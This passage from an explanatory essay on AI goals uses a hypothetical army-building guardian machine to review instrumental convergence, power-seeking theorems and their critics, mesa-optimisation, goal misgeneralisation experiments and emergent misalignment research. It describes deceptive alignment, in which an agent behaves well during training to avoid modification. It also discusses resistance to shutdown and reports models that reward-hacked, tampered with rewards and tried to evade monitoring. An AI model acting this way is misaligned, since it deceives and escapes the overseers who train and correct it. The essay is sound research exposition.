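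A goal that nobody stated can still depend heavily on how people designed the training. The researchers gave the agents boxes they could lock and a quiet period in which to lock them. The walls mattered too. In games with one hider and no walls, the agents went through only two stages, and the hiders ended up running away while using boxes as movable shields. Developers who say that their machine's army "just emerged" may be right that they never asked for one, but they should still explain why they put so many foundries in the simulation.

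### Goals that belong to a group

The hiders also divided their work. When they built a fort, each would often fetch its own box. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes in the preparation period than a lone hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. Only a team can have a division of labour, so this behaviour was collective.

It doesn't follow that the team had a goal its members lacked, because each hider was rewarded for exactly what the team was supposed to achieve. A clearer example would be a guardian machine made of many smaller systems. The foundries try to meet their production targets, the probes try to report anything that moves, and a planning system raises the targets whenever the reports increase. Together they would militarise the galaxy, although none of them aims at war.

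Whether the whole arrangement would then have war as a goal depends on what we require of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, and part of their argument concerns agents that respond to one another. In their example, two mice compete for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, so neither mouse's behaviour makes sense on its own. They suggest that researchers should question the assumption that goals inside each agent cause its behaviour, and study how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations of many agents. That seems a reasonable way to study the foundries and probes, but it is less useful for the five versions of the guardian machine, because each is a single system.

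### Two questions in one word

Suppose one researcher calls any unstated goal emergent, even one that is only a means, and another uses the word only for final goals that training produced and nobody asked for. They will disagree about whether the protector's goal of building an army is emergent, even if they agree about how the machine works, who built it and what it will do next. Their dispute is purely verbal, so more evidence about the machine won't settle it.

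They could avoid it by asking two questions instead of one. The first is where the goal came from. People stated a goal if they put it into an instruction or a reward. They implied it if they didn't state it but the machine derived it, by reasoning or by trial and error, from something they did state. People can imply a goal without consenting to it. The paperclip factory's owners implied a war fleet only in the sense that the fleet serves the goal they stated. Other goals are left over from training, and nothing in the machine's present task states or implies them. The table below calls these "learned", a narrower use of the word than the one so far.

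The other question is whether the goal is final or instrumental. Knowing the rewards does not answer it. We know exactly what the hide-and-seek agents were scored on, but they may have built forts only in order to hide, or they may have acquired a habit of building forts even when no one was looking for them. One way to find out would be to remove the seekers and see what the hiders did with the boxes.

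| Origin of the army | Army as a final goal | Army as an instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | An ordered machine that refuses to stand down | The ordered machine, which builds the army in order to obey |
| Implied | None of the five | The protector; the paperclip machine |
| Learned | The drilled machine, judging by its behaviour | The actor, whose army serves its performance |

The ordered machine is in the right-hand column because it disbands the army when its commanders tell it to. Given the same original order, a machine that had adopted the army itself as its final goal would resist the order to stand down.

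The drilled machine earned rewards for building armies, but only in simulations where an enemy was on the way. The goal in the table is to build an army in peacetime, which nobody stated. The actor's place in the table is the least certain, because if it is only continuing a text, it may have no goal for the army to serve, and then neither column fits.

None of the five machines has an implied final goal, but Asimov's robots come close, because under the Zeroth Law they protect humanity for its own sake and not as a means of obeying the original three laws.

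The table puts the protector and the paperclip machine in the same cell because it classifies only the army. The two machines build their armies for different purposes, which is why most of us would much prefer the protector.

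## Armies and searches as means to another goal

The protector and the paperclip machine arm themselves only because an enemy could stop them from achieving their goals. If the same reasoning applies to many other goals, we can infer very little about a machine's final goal from the fact that it has built a fleet.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that machines with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival, resources and power. It does not settle whether a machine's makers agreed to its pursuing them.

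### From paperclips to warships

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in 2008. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, summarise it using a paperclip maximiser, a system that always takes whichever action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. There would be fewer paperclips if somebody destroyed the system or gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. More matter and energy would mean more paperclips, so it has a reason to collect them.

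Omohundro called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge that the machine might struggle to resist. He points out that most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He lists five convergent instrumental goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

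Armies and searches for threats follow fairly easily from the list, though neither is on it. An army can protect the machine, its goal and its resources, and Bostrom mentions "perimeter defenses" as one use for spare resources. A search supplies information, which most agents can use. Bostrom also expects a sufficiently advanced machine to launch self-replicating probes, because a single successful probe could begin to colonise much of the observable universe. Those probes would be sent to gather resources, but they could also look for threats on the way.

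Bostrom allows for several exceptions. Expansion may not be worth the resources it takes if a machine has no efficient means of spaceflight, and a machine that starts late may find that others have already taken everything. If a machine is unsure whether it has powerful rivals, its reasons depend on strategic considerations that he says we do not fully understand. The guardian machine faces this uncertainty, since it is searching the galaxy to find out whether it has such rivals.

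### A worked example

Suppose the paperclip machine estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile fleet exists. We can measure each loss as a share of all the paperclips the machine expects ever to make. If the fleet exists, the machine will lose 0.95 of that total without an army and 0.05 with one. Building an army would use up 0.0005 of the total, and a search certain to find any fleet would use up 0.0001. These numbers are invented, but multiplying each loss by its probability is the standard method.

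- Doing nothing loses 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095 on average.
- Building an army now loses 0.0005 + 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00055.
- Searching first, and arming only if the search finds a fleet, loses 0.0001 + 0.001 × (0.0005 + 0.05), or about 0.00015.

For a machine that expects to make a trillion paperclips, these come to losses of 950 million, 550 million and about 150 million paperclips, so it will search first. In 999 cases out of 1,000 it will find nothing and never build an army.

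The result changes if an army takes so long to build that the machine can't raise one after detecting a fleet. It also changes, though less, if the army takes more resources to build.

| Plan | Original numbers | Too late to arm after detection | Army costs 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.00095 | 0.00095 | 0.00095 |
| Army now | 0.00055 | 0.00055 | 0.00205 |
| Search, then arm if necessary | 0.00015 | 0.00105 | 0.00015 |

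When it is too late to arm after detection, building the army now is the best plan. Searching leaves the machine 0.0001 worse off than doing nothing, because all it can do is watch the fleet arrive. Bostrom defines the value of information as the difference between how well an agent can expect to do with it and without it, so information that will never affect a decision is worth nothing.

If the machine puts the army's cost at 0.002, arming now loses to doing nothing. In symbols, with p for the probability of a threat and c for the cost of an army, arming now beats doing nothing only if

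c < p × (0.95 − 0.05)

which is 0.0009 when p is 0.001. The machine measures c by its own values. The paperclip machine counts only the steel and factory time. The protector might also count the people whom a large army would frighten, conscript or shoot by mistake, and so arrive at the higher figure. Two machines could therefore face the same threat with the same foundries, and only one of them would have a reason to arm before searching.

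The example also assumes that building an army doesn't affect the threat, but neighbours who see the foundries at work may arm too. If arming raised the chance of war from 0.001 to anything above 0.009, the machine would lose more on average by arming than by doing nothing, even at the original price.

### After a clean search

Suppose instead that the search catches only 90% of threats and never raises a false alarm, and that it finds nothing. The probability that there is still a threat is then

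0.001 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.001 × 0.9) ≈ 0.0001

An army would save 0.90 of everything valued if the threat were real, but the threat is now so unlikely that the army's expected benefit has fallen to about 0.00009. That is less than the 0.0005 that building it still uses up. A machine that wants the army only as a means will therefore stop building, but one that wants it for its own sake has no such reason to stop.

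With these numbers, a search that would catch only about 45% of threats is enough to make the army not worth building if it finds none. A second search isn't worthwhile either, because the machine would again lose 0.0001 by running it and now expects to lose only about 0.000095 by doing nothing.

The machine could stop building ships and still keep its fleet. Existing ships need only upkeep, and the machine would keep them if that came to less than 0.00009. The example covers only one period, but new enemies may appear later, so a machine that plans for a million years would have to repeat the calculation and might reasonably start building again.

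### Taking what the machine doesn't value

One invented case can't establish that most goals favour resources or power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to prove something more general about resources. They divide the universe into n regions and give the agent a utility function, a score for how good each outcome is, which adds up the scores of the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there. Some actions need resources, some produce them, and the agent can move resources between regions. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that may need resources to start but returns them all and yields something new. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels take energy to make and later produce more than that.

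Their first theorem is that if an indifferent agent can get a cheap lunch from a region without disturbing an optimal plan elsewhere, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from that region. The second theorem is stronger. Let u be the best score the agent can achieve in all the other regions without help from region i. If a cheap lunch in region i would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that scores more than u, then every optimal plan takes resources from region i.

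A third theorem covers an agent that cares about the region. Let Δuᵢ be the difference between its scores for the best and worst states of region i. The agent still takes the resources if they allow a plan elsewhere that scores more than u + Δuᵢ. A machine that cares a little about the people in region i may therefore still strip their planet of iron, if using the iron elsewhere raises its score by more than Δuᵢ.

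Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit in one region to gain energy, then use that energy to turn a 0 into a 1 somewhere else. It scores points for 1s. If it gives no weight to a region and there are enough 0s elsewhere, every optimal plan burns all the bits in that region or all but one. If it does give weight to the region, it turns what it can into 1s and burns the rest, so in both cases the region loses its original pattern, even if someone else valued it.

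The proofs assume that the agent finds the best of all possible plans, that only the final state counts, that regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, and that spare resources never do any harm. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system could maximise its score so perfectly, and that people who already accept Omohundro's argument will find the theorems trivial. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent.

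The model doesn't include armies either. One could represent an army as a resource that makes other actions possible, such as taking a planet by force. The model then predicts that the agent will trade with the inhabitants as long as trade brings in more than force would. This fairly describes what a ruthless planner would do, but whoever uses the model must supply the relative strength of the two sides, which settles most questions about armies.

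### Counting rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, took a different approach and asked which actions are best for most possible reward functions. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s, a discount rate γ that says how much future rewards count, and a probability distribution D over reward functions R, the definition is

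POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, and E takes the average over the reward functions in D. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't control. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a room where it can stand in either of two places for as long as it likes. If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, the robot's power is 1/2 when it is off, the average of one random reward, and 2/3 in the room, the average of the better of two.

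Turner and colleagues decide whether an action is best for "most" reward functions by taking a reward function and shuffling which states get which rewards. Suppose the three lasting outcomes, off and the two places in the room, have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. There are six possible orders, and off has the highest reward in two of them. In the other four, a robot that maximises its average reward over the long run stays on. With a thousand lasting alternatives, each with a different reward, off would be best in only one of every 1,001 orders.

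The more general result compares two actions, a and b. Let F(a) be all the paths through the environment that remain open after a, described by how often each path visits each state. Suppose F(a) contains a copy of F(b), so that swapping the labels of some states would turn F(b) into part of F(a). Suppose also that the agent can reach the states in question only by taking a or b. Then

P(a is optimal) ≥ P(b is optimal)

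for most ways of shuffling the rewards, whatever the discount rate. The proof works by pairing. Whenever one arrangement of rewards makes b strictly better, swapping the labels gives a partner arrangement that makes a strictly better, so b can never win the count.

Designers often represent shutdown or destruction as a state that an agent can't leave. For a guardian machine designed this way, most reward functions would therefore favour avoiding destruction. The theorem doesn't specify how to avoid it, and hiding might work as well as fighting. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents with long horizons tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower other agents. They also give an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

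Their results assume an agent that behaves optimally in a finite environment it can fully observe. In response to the objection that no real agent is like this, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) examine other ways of making decisions, including random choice and choice based on learning. They find that many are "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing what they aim at can redirect them towards different outcomes. Turner (2022) therefore claims that incentives to seek power extend to a wide range of decision procedures. This weakens the objection about optimality but leaves open which targets people will actually choose.

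### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues that the usual case for fearing power-seeking machines needs a much stronger claim than the theorems provide. It needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Showing that power would help with many goals (Goal Realization), or even that many agents will pursue it (Goal Pursuit), isn't enough.

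The worked example shows how much these claims differ. An army would reduce the damage from an attack, which is enough for Goal Realization. Goal Pursuit also requires that the machine not lose too much, by its own values, in building the army, and a loss of 0.002 is too much. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit depends on how big an army the machine builds and what it does to bystanders, which the example doesn't specify. As Thorstad says, most of us pursue money to some extent, but very few want total and permanent control over humanity.

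He has three objections to using the results of Turner and colleagues to support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The first is that the results mainly concern avoiding shutdown. They would help to explain why people couldn't switch off a machine that was already trying to disempower humanity, but they don't show that a machine would try to do so.

Next he imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, it might count sheep in thousands of slightly different ways. If Dreamland is big enough to contain a copy of all the agent's other options, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Engineers could then make a dangerous machine safe by telling it about Dreamland. If a sensible machine would instead treat all these ways of counting sheep as much the same, then the number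 of states is a poor guide to what sensible machines will do, and the argument about shutdown relies on that number too.

I think his last objection is the most important, because it concerns the word "most". Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean this person might easily have become one, and adding blackmail and murder to the options doesn't make it any more likely. Similarly, the fact that most shuffled versions of a machine's values would favour an army is no evidence that its actual values do, unless training resembles a shuffle. Turner and colleagues accept part of this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

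In an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) also complains that such models make machines both very wise and very foolish. The machines are clever enough to overpower humanity but apparently can't grasp why they shouldn't. He recognises that a machine might understand the moral reasons and still not act on them, but says that somebody has to argue for this rather than assume it.

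### Even odds

The philosopher Gallow makes a similar distinction in *Instrumental Divergence* between having something and pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become one would take too much time and would probably fail. Some people reply that acquiring resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent machine. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so people who say this are already assuming something about what the machine wants.

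Gallow also considers a machine whose desires we know nothing about, and treats those desires as a random draw. A desire function D assigns each way the world might turn out, W, a number for how much the machine would like it. Before the draw, we expect the same number for every world, numbers above and below that average are equally likely, and we can't infer anything about one number from the others. The machine then picks the action A with the highest expected utility, Σ D(W) × P_A(W), where P_A(W) is the probability of W if the machine does A.

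In a one-off decision between any two actions, such as building an army and not building one, the machine is equally likely to prefer either one. This is because every set of desires that favours the army has an equally likely counterpart that favours having none.

This is compatible with the worked example, which assumed that the machine wants something a hostile fleet would destroy. A machine with random desires is just as likely to want the fleet to win as to want it to lose.

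Gallow finds three biases, at least in some kinds of decision. Such a machine is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to keep its existing desires, and to make choices that lead to more choices later. The third bias agrees fairly well with the theorem about keeping options open, but it isn't the same as wanting to survive. If playing Russian roulette leads to another decision each time the player lives, while the safe option leads to no further decisions, the bias favours playing.

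An outcome can also be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either. Gallow concludes that these biases may give us some reason to worry about superintelligent machines, but on their own they don't make catastrophe the default outcome.

### Replies from the other side

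The most direct reply to Gallow is that nobody will build a machine with random desires. People build machines to make, protect or look after things, and most of those things are easier to destroy than to create. If we assume a goal of this kind and enough time to pursue it, the worked example applies again and the odds are no longer even. This reply requires giving up the strongest version of instrumental convergence, the claim that we can predict a machine's means while knowing almost nothing about its ends. Gallow, who assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, could accept this reply.

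The theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest a reply to Thorstad's point that agents have scruples as well as ambitions. A machine's concern for people restrains it only if that concern outweighs whatever it could do with their resources, and a more capable machine can do more with them. Human scruples are seldom tested this way, since hardly anyone has a realistic chance of taking over a planet. However, a scruple can also be a rule that the machine won't break no matter what it would gain, and the theorems give no reason to think that machines will lack such rules.

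Thorstad asks for evidence that a "wide range" of agents would pursue power catastrophically. But the argument he is criticising, which he takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is only that some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways. If the first machine to reach the galaxy's iron is one of them, it won't help much that other machines would not have sought power. This lowers the standard the argument must meet, but it still has to show that such machines are reasonably likely.

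A modest goal may not be enough to stop a machine from gathering resources. Gallow describes a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It doesn't develop advanced technology or hoard resources, because doing so would delay the milk. But Bostrom argues that a modest goal can still give a machine reason to take endless precautions. A machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then check the count again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if checking has no downside and the machine has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and collecting the resources to do so.

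He makes the same point about security. A machine that cared only about what happens on its home planet would still have a reason to harvest resources from the rest of the cosmos, because it could use them to build ever stronger defences around the planet. Each new defence would bring less benefit, but resources would also become easier to obtain as technology improved.

In the worked example, an army was worth about 0.00009 after the clean search, less than the 0.0005 the machine would have given up to build it, so the machine stopped. If automated foundries reduce that amount to 0.00001, an army is worth building again, although the probability of a threat hasn't changed. We therefore can't conclude that a machine that keeps building in a galaxy that looks empty is building an army for its own sake, because it may have found a way to build with fewer resources.

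This argument works only while a machine gives up almost nothing to get extra security. The milk machine has a deadline, so every precaution uses up some of its time. The protector may also have reason to avoid strip-mining other people's planets, however easy the mining is. Limiting a machine's time, or making it count what it uses up, should therefore restrain it rather more than limiting how much it is supposed to produce, which does little.

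Another proposal is to build machines that accept any plan that is good enough, an idea Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace to the economist Herbert Simon. In the original example, a machine that accepts any expected loss below 0.001 could do nothing, since that has an expected loss of 0.00095. But arming at once would also meet the threshold, so the machine would no longer have a reason to prefer an army, though it could still build one.

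### Survival first

Freestone, in *There is only one goal or drive*, argues that self-perpetuation is the final goal, if anything is, whereas the arguments above all treat survival as a means to something else. Anything that fails to keep itself going will disappear before it can do much else, so a paperclip maximiser should put its own preservation before paperclips. On this view, other apparent goals last only as long as they serve self-perpetuation.

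Freestone's model is biological evolution. Certain bacteria live inside a species of squid, and their glow hides the squid's outline from predators below. The squid feeds them in return. It would be odd to describe the bacteria's survival as a means to glowing. They glow because bacteria that glowed in the right place left more copies of themselves.

The argument moves too quickly from what a system needs to what the system is for. A car needs wheels to get to the seaside, but having wheels isn't the purpose of the trip. Machines also don't have to survive by their own efforts, since people keep useful ones running. And a paperclip maximiser that works as described would melt itself down if that doubled the world's supply of paperclips. Bostrom suggests that preserving a goal may be more fundamental than preserving a particular body, because software can copy itself and leave the copy to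 pursue the goal.

Freestone's account is more convincing for machines that reproduce. If the guardian machine's probes build copies of themselves, and the copies sometimes differ, after enough generations most probes will descend from those that were best at getting copied. They might still carry the original order to protect people or paperclips. But a probe that ignored the order and used the time to make another copy would tend to leave more descendants. After a few million years, the galaxy could be full of well-armed probes that no longer protect anything in particular.

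## Goals that training puts into a model

Training, like the copying of probes, is a form of selection. Developers repeatedly adjust a network and keep the changes that raise its score, which produces a model whose inner workings nobody chose. If the model has a goal, it may differ from the one the developers were scoring.

### An optimiser inside an optimiser

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything, although the person who designed it did.

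A training procedure searches through possible settings of a network for those that score well. The procedure is the base optimiser, and the score is the base objective. The drilled machine earned its rewards by building armies. Suppose its developers based those rewards on how many people were alive at the end of each simulated war, so that building armies earned rewards by saving lives. The base objective would then be the number of survivors.

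The trained network may be just a set of reflexes that start a foundry whenever a certain pattern appears on the radar. Or it may contain a search of its own, in which it predicts where several plans would lead and picks the best. In that case it is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is Greek for below), and the standard it uses to compare plans is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever standard happened to produce good scores in training, not one that somebody wrote down. Once training ends, it guides the machine's actions without the base objective.

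A system's behavioural objective is the goal an observer would infer from a perfect record of its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a brick arguably has one, if "behave like a brick" counts, so finding a behavioural objective does not prove that the system runs an internal search.

The outer alignment problem is to make the base objective match what the developers intend. If they want people to live well but the objective counts only survivors, a machine that locks everyone in a bunker will score highly. The inner alignment problem is to make the mesa-objective match the base objective, and it remains even if the base objective is exactly what the developers intend. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both can go wrong at once, so developers could train a machine on the wrong objective and the machine could learn to pursue yet another.

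Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be more useful in more varied environments. Simple rules are enough for noughts and crosses, but nobody could prepare a rule for every fleet in a galaxy. Their toy model assumes that training can supply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of options, and that there are N situations, each of which needs a different response. A model that does x bits of searching for itself uses up f(x) of the P bits, and training spreads the rest evenly over the situations. Each situation then gets

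(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and training favours the x that makes this largest. Say P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x. With 5 situations, a network that does no searching gets 200 bits for each, and one built entirely for search gets only 100. With 100 situations the figures are 10 and 100, so search wins easily. The model is crude, as they admit, but it suggests that a machine responsible for a galaxy is a likelier mesa-optimiser than one that plays noughts and crosses.

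### Proxies that work in training

A mesa-optimiser is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not everywhere else. Often this happens because it has learned a proxy for the base objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call proxy alignment. They give the example of a cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. It cleans well until it learns that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Another robot's objective is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors because they are the easiest source of dust, until it finds the soil in a potted plant and vacuums that instead.

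A clean floor is a side effect of sweeping, but for the second robot it is a by-product of the easiest way to get something else. A goal involving armies can be a proxy in either way. One machine might want armies, and the people in its simulations would survive as a side effect. Another might want conscripts and protect people because only the living can enlist. Its makers would be pleased with it during the war, but it would refuse to let the conscripts go home afterward.

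### How a means becomes an end

Consider two candidates for the drilled machine. One wants to keep people safe, and in each simulation it works out that an army would help. The other wants an army. There is an enemy on the way in every simulated war, so both machines build armies, save the same people and get the same score. Hubinger and colleagues summarise the difficulty in two lines:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

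π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's settings and π_θ for the policy they produce. In the first line, training selects the settings whose policy does best by the base objective. In the second, the machine chooses the policy that does best by its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective does not appear in the first line, so training can affect it only through what the machine does.

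This is a problem even when the simulations contain enough information to tell the two goals apart. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent earns a reward when the lamp comes on. The delay proves that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that wants to press buttons and an agent that wants light both press the button as often as they can, so selection cannot favor one over the other. Similarly, a simulated army might take ten years to drive off an enemy, with no reward until it succeeds. A careful reader of the records would see that the reward was for safety, but a machine that wants an army would still have built one and earned the reward.

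Nothing so far makes training more likely to produce one machine than the other, but there are reasons it might favor the one that wants an army. One is that this machine doesn't have to work out in every war that armies save people. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as computation that training has already done for the model. They give the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes, and so has to work out that a stubbed toe would slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas ordinary children avoid stubbing their toes because they dislike pain. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about food. Evolution could have given people only a drive for descendants, from which they would infer the need for hot meals, but it gave them a separate desire for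 hot meals.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the machine that wants safety sees the need for an army in 49 wars out of 50 and loses everything in the fiftieth, while the machine that wants an army never makes that mistake. If training consists only of wars, the second machine scores 2% better. Now add some peaceful simulations, in which an unnecessary army lowers the score by 10%. If q is the share of simulations that are peaceful, the machine that wants safety does better when

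0.10 × q > 0.02 × (1 − q)

which means when more than one simulation in six is peaceful. If it misjudged only one war in 1,000, about one peaceful simulation in 100 would be enough. A machine that reasons better therefore needs less peace in its training.

In practice, training changes one network gradually rather than choosing between two finished machines. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that proxy goals often develop first because they need fewer working parts. A network that already has the goal of building armies might then keep it for some time, even if a network with the goal of safety would score better.

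### Behaving well until training ends

More varied training might teach the machine to hide a bad mesa-objective instead of correcting it. In this case, called deceptive alignment, the mesa-optimiser learns what the base objective is without adopting it, and scores well only so that training does not change its own objective.

In Hubinger and colleagues' example, an agent moves around a three-by-three grid. Training favours corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B as many times as possible. There are five rounds, and training can change the agent only after rounds one and two. If the agent goes to B in the first round, training gives it the goal of reaching A, so it visits B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it keeps its own goal and can visit B in the remaining three. Similarly, a machine that wants armies might disband them in every peaceful simulation and start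 building them after deployment.

Three conditions have to hold. The machine's objective must extend beyond the next change to its network, or it has no reason to protect that objective from change. It must have some idea of what training is selecting for. And it must expect the threat of modification to end, because otherwise it gains nothing by waiting.

The drilled machine might not meet the first condition. If each simulated war is separate from the next, a network whose goal covers only the present war could do just as well as one that plans beyond it. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would encourage longer-term goals. They were also reasoning about future systems, and wrote in 2019 that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers.

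### Coins, keys and trees

Goal misgeneralisation concerns only behaviour, like that of the agent that kept collecting shields, so a set of reflexes can produce it. A mesa-optimiser may also have exactly the right objective. Langosco and colleagues therefore treat the two as distinct, and say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points by reaching a coin, avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right, and then put the coin somewhere else. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, dodging enemies as skilfully as before.

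Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made agents much better at going for it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that even mild variety was enough. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that also learned to go for the coin by continuing to learn in levels where the coin had moved, although it received no information about rewards in those levels.

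In the keys-and-chests experiment, agents kept collecting keys that they couldn't use. The game displays the keys an agent is carrying in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues saw agents sometimes spend the rest of an episode trying to reach those displayed keys, which served no purpose, while a chest stood unopened.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains why training had not prevented this. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves almost like one that values only chests, because both need every key. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the difference is obvious because the agent that values keys makes long detours for keys it doesn't need. The simulated wars resemble the mazes with 3 keys because another warship is always useful.

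Shah and colleagues also trained an agent to chop down trees. It lived on a ten-by-ten grid that held up to ten trees and earned a point for each one it felled. With n trees left, the probability that a new one would appear was

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n)/log 11)

which is about 0.29 with nine trees, 0.09 with one and one in a million with none. The agent learned continuously, without a separate period of testing and without anyone restoring the grid.

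At first the agent was too clumsy to do any harm, so every improvement in its chopping earned more reward. Then, in most of the 256 copies the researchers were running, it became good enough to clear the grid completely. It got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave trees alone when few were left. In other runs the researchers stopped trees from regrowing on an empty grid, and the agent never recovered.

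The agent's own success created the unfamiliar situation. A guardian machine that destroys its last enemy puts itself in the same position, and it may have no equivalent of the one-in-a-million tree from which to learn better. We can't infer from these experiments how often to expect such failures. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation.

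### Language models that learn to cheat

Language models can misgeneralise without any change to the network. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown quantities and then works out the sum. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering.

More recent work concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, then behaves badly on unrelated questions. The behaviour is emergent in that training produced it without anyone stating it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is broad but uneven. The model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.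 Part of the result may therefore come from earlier training, which would make these models a mixture of the drilled machine and the actor.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) tested whether rewarding a model for cheating would give it worse aims in general. The experiments, run at the UK's AI Security Institute, used four open models, two from the Olmo family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. The models earned rewards for programs that passed certain tests, and the researchers left three ways to cheat. In one version, they described the cheats and asked the models not to use them. All four learned to cheat anyway under most settings.

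In another version, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts that described the cheats. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The highest average rate of misaligned behaviour across six evaluations was 12.8%, but most of that came from one evaluation, Frame Colleague, where the rate was 65%. On three of the others, it was between 2.5% and 5.5%.

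The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of cheating. A copy of that model trained the same way, but with the cheats disabled, also became slightly more misaligned. Two of the four models became more misaligned after training on the invented documents alone, before they had earned any rewards. When the researchers accidentally combined the two versions, the largest model became significantly less misaligned. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the cheating was consistent but the broader misalignment was not.

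*Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports a more definite result with a much larger model, Hacker-Opus, which is the size of Claude Opus. The researchers trained it on 80 production environments (training tasks in real use) in which they knew it could cheat. In simulated tests, it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. But it remained aligned in evaluations where nothing was clearly grading it. It seems to have learned to pursue reward within the current episode by almost any means. That aim is broader than any single cheat but much narrower than general hostility.

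A guardian machine with the same goal would build an army if it thought the grader liked armies, but might not build one if nobody was grading it.

### Does the model have one goal?

The framework is easiest to apply to a machine with a single mesa-objective, but a trained network may contain many habits, each tied to certain circumstances. Langosco and colleagues found something like this even in CoinRun. Their agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was at the end wall. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept going all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value reaching the wall and the actor had learned to move right, but neither had learned to get the coin.

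If a small network in a simple game had no single objective, we should hesitate to attribute one to Hacker-Opus, which behaves differently when a grader is present. But a system that plans over long periods may have to reconcile its habits. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals* argues that capable systems based on language models will probably reason about their goals eventually, and will make decisions in broader contexts even if they don't. That reasoning might turn a collection of habits into something more like a single aim. It could also lead the machine to discard a silly habit, so it is not obviously bad.

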